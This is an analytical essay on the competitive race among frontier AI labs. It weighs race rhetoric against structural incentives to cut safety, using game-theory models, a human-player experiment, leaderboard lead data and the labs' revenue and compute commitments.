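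OpenAI responded by concentrating on revenue. A memo from its president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main measure of success before a planned share sale in 2027, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), employees are to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining users. Time discounting normally means that a dollar counts for less the later it arrives. At an illustrative rate of 20% a year, $1 billion that arrives six months late counts as $913 million. A manager who held a model back for safety tests would see this measure fall, but it would not count any harm the tests prevented to people outside the company.

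The evidence for the last step, that the revenue target affects the release date, is much weaker. The reports describe pressure to sell, not orders to release earlier or test less. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 after at least one tester had complained bitterly, but the complaints were about how the model worked with people, not safety, and companies often overrule testers. In August, with most of the compute plan already in place, OpenAI had slowed its training at great cost after the Hugging Face breach. A revenue target can also be a reason to wait, since a disappointing model brings in less money. But that is a reason to fix problems customers would notice, and they rarely notice a missing test for biological weapons.

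OpenAI's rivals can complete the cycle because they see its contracts and releases. A lab that thinks OpenAI has bought the chips it will need in 2028 has a reason to sign its own contracts, and then needs a revenue forecast large enough to justify them. Anthropic's commitments are now larger than OpenAI's, though that may reflect its faster sales growth more than any fear of OpenAI.

### What defenders of the story reply

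Defenders can point to sales figures as evidence that the rivalry is real. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu. GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of customers' spending on models through programming interfaces, against 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. Customers do move, and labs have to respond. This is good evidence against the view that labs invented their rivalry, but Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that American labs are racing, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already described competition between companies in 2018. The figures don't show that losing customers ruins a lab.

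Defenders can also say that a story may be both useful and true. Microsoft's executives had nothing to sell when they worried in private about Google in 2019. That answers the charge of insincerity, at least in their case, but not the charge that the story makes itself true. In a bank run, for example, depositors hear a rumour that their bank will fail and withdraw their money, and the bank then fails only because they believed the rumour.

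The comparison with bank runs also raises a problem for the critics. A depositor who stays calm while everyone else panics loses their savings, so telling one depositor to ignore the rumour does little good. Governments reduced bank runs mainly by insuring deposits, which made it safe to stay calm. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays whose contributors warn that the race framing can be self-fulfilling and narrow political choices. Better language might help prevent a race, but it won't do much for a lab that already has good reason to think its rivals are hurrying, because that lab needs some assurance about what they will do.

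The strongest reply to the charge that the race story is self-serving is that some people who tell it also ask for regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns of the dangers of a Chinese lead and has also called for American labs to slow down, which would be odd if the warning were only a way to avoid rules. Requests for limits on chip exports are weak evidence of good faith, because the limits mainly burden Anthropic's competitors. Requests for rules that would delay Anthropic's own models are better evidence, although some critics suspect that even these rules would protect the leading labs.

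OpenAI's record is more mixed. The company has called for government intervention to pace AI development. Yet Brockman joined Andreessen Horowitz in launching Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to back candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies it says would help China gain superiority in AI. Legislators who hear both messages could reasonably ask OpenAI which bill it would support.

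## The structural case: incentives cut safety whatever story is told

Some economists and AI researchers think labs would cut safety even if nobody talked about winning the race, so it matters little who tells that story or whether they mean it. Safety work slows a lab down, while much of the harm from skipping it falls on other people. In their view, labs race because they benefit from it, and the race leads to the rhetoric.

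### Safety as a market failure

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and it is a standard cause of market failure. As an illustration, suppose another month of testing would cost a lab $500 million in delayed sales and prevent $2 billion of expected harm, but only $200 million of that harm would fall on the lab, through lawsuits and lost customers. Skipping the extra testing would leave the lab $300 million better off and everyone else $1.8 billion worse off.

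This lab would skip the test even if it were a monopolist. But competition makes waiting more expensive, because customers who would have waited a month for a monopolist's model can buy someone else's. Suppose competition raises the cost of the delay to $1.5 billion. A lab that would bear $1 billion of the harm itself would have run the test as a monopolist, but now it skips it.

The structural case doesn't cover safety work that helps to sell a model, only the precautions that customers don't notice or won't pay for.

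Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI, and the paper came out the same month as Microsoft's deal with the company. They argued that competitive pressure could lead companies to underinvest in making their systems safe, secure and good for society. They saw this as a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. They didn't think this outcome was inevitable, and looked for conditions that make cooperation more likely.

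### How a rival limits the leader's safety

The best-known model of the problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

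A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how bad it is to lose. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's ability, with the leader ahead by D. The leader's safety follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the other team lets it win, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the other team can expect s(1 − e).
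2. To win instead, the other team has to make up for its lower capability by choosing safety just below s − D. It can then expect about s − D.
3. It will overtake if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or total safety if D/e is 1 or more.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With D at 0.2, doubling e from 0.4 to 0.8 halves the leader's safety.

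| How bad it is to lose (e) | Leader's safety when D is 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle rows, the team behind gains nothing by overtaking. When e is 0.4, it can win with safety of 0.3, which is worth 0.3 to it, or let the leader win, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. When e is 0.8, both options are worth 0.05.

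These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a lab with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and a real lab would not be. The direction of the effects still applies to real labs. A longer lead makes the leader safer, and a greater fear of losing makes it less safe. If the teams are exactly level and e is above 0, neither takes any precautions.

### Where belief enters the model

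The falling-behind claim enters the model through e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, suggests two reasons a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Being first may not be a very strong advantage, or the disaster may threaten an economy the firm cares about. So e partly reflects facts about the market, such as how easily customers can switch.

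But nobody knows those facts yet, so a lab can only act on its estimate of them. Rhetoric can therefore change the incentives the model describes. For example, if investors persuade a lab that second place means ruin, its e rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the leader's safety halves even though neither team's technology has changed.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but the four steps of the derivation use only the e of the team behind, so only that team's fear of losing matters. A leader that doesn't mind losing would still cut its safety to D/e, because otherwise the other team would win with even fewer precautions. This reasoning is close to Anthropic's argument for rival-dependent promises. It also means that calming the leader does little good while the team behind is still afraid.

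Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering e, the enmity between teams, by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They also expect that having fewer teams would reduce the risk in most cases. In their model, if capability ranges from 0 to 1, e is 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

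Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know everything about each other's ability, because they sometimes find that they are almost level and drop nearly all their precautions. Emery-Xu's later paper, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, compares races in which teams know only their own ability with races in which they know everyone's. It finds that knowing everyone's ability instead lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive, partly because teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

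### When firms can hold back without a contract

The teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and can see each other do so. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

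The firms' behaviour depends on the size of that risk, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an "effective hazard". In one of their examples, safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
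| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

Pacing can last because each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will too, so it gains no lasting lead. A firm that is ahead may slow down and let the other catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead covers the initial slowdown. Once rivals have caught up, the promise applies only if every close rival can make a strong case for its own safety.

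The structural case is weakest in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where both firms would be better off pacing. Yet a leader that slows down while its rival is determined to race ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. The technology and payoffs are the same either way, so whether the firms race or pace depends on what each expects the other to do. The critics are therefore right that a race story can be self-fulfilling in this range.

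Expectations matter much less when the hazard is either low or high. If it is low, firms can't sustain pacing permanently, however much they trust each other. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier for firms that also cared about losses to society.

### Hidden models and the value of a secret lead

The loss a firm suffers from its rival's progress plays a similar role to e but can have the opposite effect. A larger loss makes pacing easier, as long as firms see each other's progress immediately. If the loss rises from 1 to 1.5 in the example, the smallest effective hazard at which pacing can last falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Racing together is less attractive because the rival's progress wipes out most of what each firm gains from its own.

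Secrecy reverses this. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, some months after building it, the firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead that its rival can't erase by racing later. The more a firm would lose from its rival's progress, the more this lead is worth. So fear of falling behind does the most damage when labs can hide their best models, as they now routinely do.

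Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is low, no firm will pace, however quickly rivals can see its progress. When the hazard is high enough, pacing can survive any delay in seeing that progress. At levels in between, pacing survives only if the delay is short. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside labs, such as METR, could shorten the delay. OpenAI has since let METR and others in to examine alignment and safeguards, but shortening the delay would also require rivals to learn how capable its unreleased models are.

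This result is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because teams in the 2013 model choose only once. Learning that a rival is close then only gives them a reason to cut safety. In the newer model, teams can respond to each other, so being watched also deters them from speeding up. The newer model fits labs better, since they release AI systems every few months and constantly revise their plans.

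### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh. It argues that because a catastrophe would hit every competitor, the risk is the same for each of them whether they deploy sooner or later, so it cancels out of their decisions. Even the prospect of a larger catastrophe therefore does nothing to stop the race.

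For example, suppose a rival is about to release a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A lab that holds back its own model still faces that 5% risk. If releasing its model would add no further danger, the risk is the same either way, so whether the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or end civilisation makes no difference to the lab's choice. But if its release would raise the chance to 6%, the size of the loss matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large danger deters racing because the leader's own speed creates the danger and slowing down reduces it.

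So the disagreement is about how much danger one lab adds. The cancelling argument applies much better to misuse, where a criminal can turn to a rival's model, than to accidents.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the chance that artificial general intelligence, when it arrives, causes a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect the winner's success to have negative value.

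Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is the cancelling argument again, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which could leave all of them better off.

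The model also explains how a lab could sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, which some people doubt. Even a firm that cares only about profit may want rules that bind everyone, because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A sincere request for regulation therefore doesn't show that a lab is acting out of public spirit.

Restricting resources, such as chips, has mixed effects. In the model, firms with more resources always reach general intelligence sooner on average. But when there are few competitors, firms with more resources may also spend more of them on safety, so limiting chips could make such an industry more dangerous. The economists therefore see merit in combining fewer competitors with more support for each. That would be in tension with antitrust policy, which usually tries to keep the number of competitors high.

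### How much of the race comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify how much of labs' haste comes from competition, which none of the models above does. In Gan's model, three labs choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

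When the labs race, they spend half their compute on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule set to maximise their combined payoff, they would spend only 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. Gan's rule counts only the labs' own losses, so in this scenario racing is bad for the labs even without counting the harm to the public.

Gan measures the pressure to hurry by asking how much an extra month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points, which come from three sources:

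- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because money that arrives later is worth less.
- Shared hazard accounts for 0.50 points, because each lab counts only its own third of the losses its speed may cause.
- The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 7.5 points, because a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win.

Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that result. The contest's apparently overwhelming strength therefore comes from this assumption, not from measurement. The 7.5 points are what remains after accounting for discounting and shared hazard, so they would also include anything else that makes labs hurry, such as pride or a founder's convictions.

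Gan also calculates how much of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule would disappear without the contest. The amount depends on how dangerous full-speed development is and on whether the shared hazard problem has already been removed, because the problem and the contest multiply each other's effects.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
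|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. The second row is more relevant for readers who think 75% is far too high, and there the contest explains less than half the difference on average. If the figure is below about 12%, Gan's labs never settle on spending half their compute, however strong the contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report typical estimates of 5% to 10%, although those do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

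Belief matters in Gan's model too. In the baseline, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. If a head start were half as decisive, the labs would cut research from 50% of their compute to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. In the model, a story that doubled labs' estimate of how decisive a head start is could therefore raise the risk by 26 percentage points.

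Gan's results also make it hard to argue that a lab's restraint is futile unless its rivals join in. If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the others slow only from 50% to 35%, but the chance of catastrophe still falls by 18 percentage points, to 57%. Gan stresses that this is only 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The result assumes that each lab's models add their own danger, so it fits accidents better than misuse.

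Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect, because labs would use some of the extra protection to race faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, but labs would raise research from 50% to 75%. Gan draws the same conclusion about the September accord at the White House, which calls for audits but doesn't limit speed.

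If labs published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### An experiment with human players

Models show what follows from their assumptions, but people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a simple race with real players. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished. Their main regressions cover 338 players and 2,888 choices.

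Each player represented a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit of play money if both moves were safe and 2 units if both were unsafe. If the moves differed, the player who made the unsafe move earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

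The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units, and if they tied, each got 50. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a player whose moves were unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

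The three groups faced very different incentives, as a calculation for a nine-round game (the expected length) shows.

| Maximum risk | Expected units each if both always play safe | Expected units each if both always play unsafe | Share of moves that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

*The last column covers the second round onwards.*

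At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always took risks could expect to earn about an eighth as much as two cautious players. Players still chose the unsafe move more than half the time.

### What the experiment found and didn't find

Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered their main hypotheses, filing them publicly before collecting data so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected unsafe play to depend on people's willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles. The data supported neither hypothesis.

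The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that players weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group played unsafe more often. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in the regressions, which account for earlier moves and players' backgrounds. Also, 69% of the group's players were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. These problems make it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the lower risk.

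The findings about competition are exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed in advance to testing for them. The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. In the two most detailed regressions, for a player who had just played safe and whose lead or deficit was about average, the odds of turning unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent's last move was unsafe rather than safe. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057, against the usual cutoff of 0.05).

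The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often after a round in which both had played safe. This result is just significant at the 5% level in one detailed regression (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), which differs only in leaving out the player's first move. After players had made an unsafe move themselves, however, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to make another. One possible reason is that people who like the unsafe move keep choosing it, which also puts them ahead.

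Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the regressions show only associations, because each move depends on everything both players did before it. They also built a model in which players copy successful strategies, and it reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups. But the best-fitting version relies on a lot of random behaviour, so it only modestly supports their explanation.

### From small stakes to companies

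Players received a fixed £2 and could earn a bonus of at most £5 for the whole session. With so little to lose, a person may take a risk just to make the game more interesting. A lab's leaders have billions of dollars at stake, and they have lawyers, a board and months to decide. They also deal with the same rivals year after year, whereas these players were anonymous and never met again. Larger stakes might make companies more careful or more afraid of losing.

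The experiment's design is a bigger problem for the structural case. An unsafe move put only the player who made it at risk, which left out the harm to outsiders that makes underinvestment in safety a market failure. Every player had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. The instructions also told every player that they were racing for supremacy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the incentives from the effect of that story.

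It does offer some evidence about how unsafe behaviour might spread. Many players took risks that were bad for both sides, and they were more likely to do so after seeing their opponent take one. They didn't need a strong appetite for risk to act this way. If companies behave similarly, a lab should be more likely to loosen its safety rules after a rival visibly loosens its own than after slipping in the rankings. Outsiders can check the order of events because labs publish their safety frameworks and date each revision.

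## Does falling behind ruin an AI company?

Unlike the players in that experiment, labs don't know what losing would cost them, and models of the race use an assumed figure. But most well-known labs have been behind at some point since 2022, so there is now a record of what happened to them.

For this test of the business version of the claim, a lab is behind when a rival has released a clearly better model. It is ruined when it closes, or when it gives up its independence because it can't pay for the next model. A bad quarter or a lower valuation doesn't count as ruin. If the claim is right, leads should last, labs that fall behind should rarely catch up, and those that don't catch up should be ruined.

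### How long a lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines many AI benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since early 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

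The seven-week figure overstates how fast a lab loses its lead, because a lab can overtake its own model. By Epoch AI's scores, Google led for just over three weeks in late 2025, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI then stayed in first place for about six months by releasing successively better models, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026. According to ProPakistani, it was the first Anthropic model to lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier.

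Even that change of leader was close to a tie. One version of Epoch AI's table has Fable 5 at 161.0, slightly below the OpenAI model it was said to have overtaken, and both scores are uncertain by several points. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the lead than any Google model had been since February. By mid-November, the top two were newer models from the same two labs, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

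Which model leads also depends on the task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering, which matters a great deal to the businesses that buy these models. A lab whose model is second overall can therefore still lead in a commercially important area.

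### What happened to the labs that fell behind

Google is the clearest example of an AI company recovering after falling behind. It was well ahead of Microsoft in 2019, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and then GPT-4, which no other company, including Google, could beat for a year. By November 2025, Google had the highest-scoring model in the world, though it held that position for only three weeks.

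Anthropic passed OpenAI in valuation while OpenAI still had the better model. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in late May 2026, above the $852 billion they had put on OpenAI in March, but Anthropic's technical recovery came only with Fable 5 on June 9. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, credits Anthropic's coding tools and its hold on business customers. Nearly two years without the top-ranked model had evidently not put those customers off.

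Meta fell behind and has partly recovered. After its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, it rebuilt its AI work around a new lab led by Alexandr Wang, previously of Scale AI. A year later it released Muse Spark, which was about four months behind the best models.

That estimate comes from finding the earliest rival model that scored at least as high on Epoch AI's index. The same method gives rough lags for other labs in the first half of 2026.

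| Lab | Model | Score | First rival to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max, May | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 months |
| Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.2, June | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
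| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, April | 148.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | 149.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8½ months |

*Calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates. The scores are uncertain enough to move a lag by a few months.*

The Chinese labs have stayed in business while several months behind the leading labs. DeepSeek and Zhipu even release their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run for free. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lab must lead to survive. But a lab can survive without making a profit, and one with a patient owner or a supportive government can lose money for a long time.

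xAI, Elon Musk's lab, went the other way. Its Grok 4 matched a three-month-old OpenAI model in July 2025, but by the following April it was about eight months behind. In between, in February 2026, it became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI could have carried on alone, so it might count as a ruined lab under the definition above. Its owners hardly look ruined, however. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, as CBS News noted, and its own prospectus shows Anthropic paying $1.25 billion a month to use one of its data centres. If a lab can't make the best use of its chips, it may be able to rent them to a lab that can.

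Two smaller companies fit the claim better. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and less than a year later Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. Google hired the founders of Character.AI in August 2024. The company continued as a chatbot service but declared bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported. It was also facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, so weak models were not its only problem.

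Money explains these outcomes better than rank does. Google and Meta could fund years of catching up from advertising revenue, and Anthropic had backing from Amazon and Google. Inflection had a large sum by ordinary standards but no comparable income. With so few cases this is only a pattern, but it supports the investors' claim that capital matters, not their claim that a lost lead can't be regained.

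### OpenAI's bad autumn

OpenAI's trouble in late 2026 looks like the start of the ruin the claim predicts. Its annualized revenue stalled at about $50 billion, roughly 20% below its internal expectations (Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026)). It has also lowered the valuation it is seeking in its unfinished funding round from at least $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion (The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026)). An investor with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic thought Anthropic's share sale had hurt OpenAI more than anyone else, according to Landymore.

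But OpenAI had not fallen behind on the usual measures. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on Epoch AI's index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on a test covering eleven fields, from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering. Theo Browne, the tester who wrote the angry letter about it, did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. OpenAI therefore lost momentum with a model that ranked near the top but that many customers didn't enjoy using, and releasing it sooner would not have helped.

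The race does not fully explain OpenAI's funding problem, because investors had other reasons for doubt. In September, OpenAI told them that its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had reported the month before. AI shares were falling generally, and Landymore reports that investors were worried about how fast OpenAI was spending.

OpenAI is not ruined yet. A valuation of $1.25 trillion would be almost 50% higher than its valuation in March, and the company says that annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. The Financial Times thought it too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry.

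### Why contracts make a lag dangerous

A lab that falls behind technically can usually hire people, copy what works and try again, but getting out of a contract for chips is harder.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Funds available | $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line, before its share sale | $130 billion on its balance sheet in December |
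| Compute and infrastructure commitments | $895.4 billion over about two decades | $750 billion through 2030 |

*OpenAI's revenue follows from Huxiu's estimate that Anthropic's was 1.7 times as large.*

The two companies' commitments are similar in size, but OpenAI's fall due sooner. Anthropic's come to about $45 billion a year if spread evenly over twenty years, and its revenue is already running at $68 billion a year. OpenAI's come to about $150 billion a year if spread evenly over the five years to 2030, three times its current revenue. Neither company will pay in equal instalments, and Anthropic will owe a lot early on because of its five-year chip leases, but OpenAI still has less time to raise its revenue enough to cover its commitments. It expects to use up $45 billion this year, and at that rate $130 billion would last a little under three years.

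Anthropic's more comfortable position still depends on growth. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates from the first version of the filing that Anthropic had committed to pay about 70% of the $630 billion in its main infrastructure deals, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, or $1 for every $41 of the $441 billion in fixed payments.

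Without such contracts, a lab that fell behind could in principle stop training new models, sell its old ones at a good margin and shrink slowly. By Kahn's account, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. Long contracts prevent a slow decline because they oblige the lab to keep paying for research-scale computing after it has stopped doing the research.

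Competition can reduce revenue even when customers stay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced the quarter's growth by about $600 million. Anthropic's operating margin, adjusted for share-based pay and donations, fell from 19% to 15%, mostly because of expensive short-term compute. A lab with a worse model would probably have to discount more.

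A lab with too many chips can sometimes rent them out, as SpaceX does. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter, so there were willing customers. Renting works if one lab falls behind while the others keep growing, but not if demand for AI disappoints across the industry, because every lab would then have spare chips at the same time. Investors seem aware of this risk, since shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 12% on the day news of OpenAI's stalled revenue spread.

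Some of the danger that people attribute to falling behind comes from committing to spend too much, which can get the leading company into trouble too. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks Anthropic can easily pay for its contracts if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but might struggle if demand for Claude Code and its other products is close to saturation. In that case, Anthropic could have the best model in the world and still be unable to pay for its data centres.

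### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose a lab's quarterly revenue has just grown by 45% to $16.8 billion, figures close to Anthropic's for the third quarter. The lab has a new model ready but delays its release to spend three more months on safety work, and revenue doesn't grow in that time. The outcome then depends on its customers.

These figures are illustrative. One column assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at 45% per quarter, which is very optimistic, and the other assumes 20%.

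| What happens | Revenue over the next year if growth is 45% a quarter | Revenue over the next year if growth is 20% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | $185 billion | $108 billion |
| Growth stops for one quarter, then resumes | $128 billion | $90 billion |
| A fifth of revenue leaves for good, then growth resumes | $102 billion | $72 billion |
| A fifth of revenue leaves every quarter | $40 billion | $40 billion |

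If growth resumes where it stopped, the delay costs $57 billion in the fast case and $18 billion in the slow one. These losses are large enough that a chief executive might resist a delay without believing that leads are permanent. But the lab still ends the year much bigger than it began. Even in the slow case with a delay, it takes in $90 billion, compared with the $67 billion it would have taken in at its starting rate.

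The loss also has a limit. A lab that pauses for one quarter and then grows as before stays one quarter behind where it would have been. If its market levels off at $60 billion a quarter, the lab reaches that level three months late and loses nothing more after that. In total, the delay costs it $60 billion minus $16.8 billion, or about $43 billion.

If a fifth of the customers never come back and the lab can't replace them, it will be $12 billion short every quarter indefinitely once the market has levelled off. This is the case that would justify real fear of a delay, but it would ruin the lab only if its costs were too high for the smaller business to cover.

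Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, an annual rate of $70 billion. In the table, only a lab that loses a fifth of its revenue every quarter fails to cover that. But Anthropic's expenses rose by 65% in a single quarter. If contracts pushed them to $100 billion over the next year, a lab growing at 20% would cover them only without a delay. The delay would then look like the cause of the failure, even though the lab had left itself no room for any setback, including a model that customers disliked.

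The assumption that growth stops completely is probably too harsh. Anthropic's existing customers have been increasing their spending rapidly, and they would not all stop doing so because the next model was late. OpenAI's autumn is about the closest thing to a real test, though its model was disappointing rather than late. Two flat months left its annualized revenue around $12 billion lower than it had expected, which is painful but affordable for a company with $130 billion. It will take at least a few more quarters to see whether the customers OpenAI lost come back.

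### What past recoveries can't show

Google, Anthropic and Meta all regained ground after falling behind, but this happened while people did most AI research, and people can move between labs. Rivals can't hire a lab's unreleased models, so once those models do most of the research, the short leads of past years will be a poor guide to how long a lead will last.

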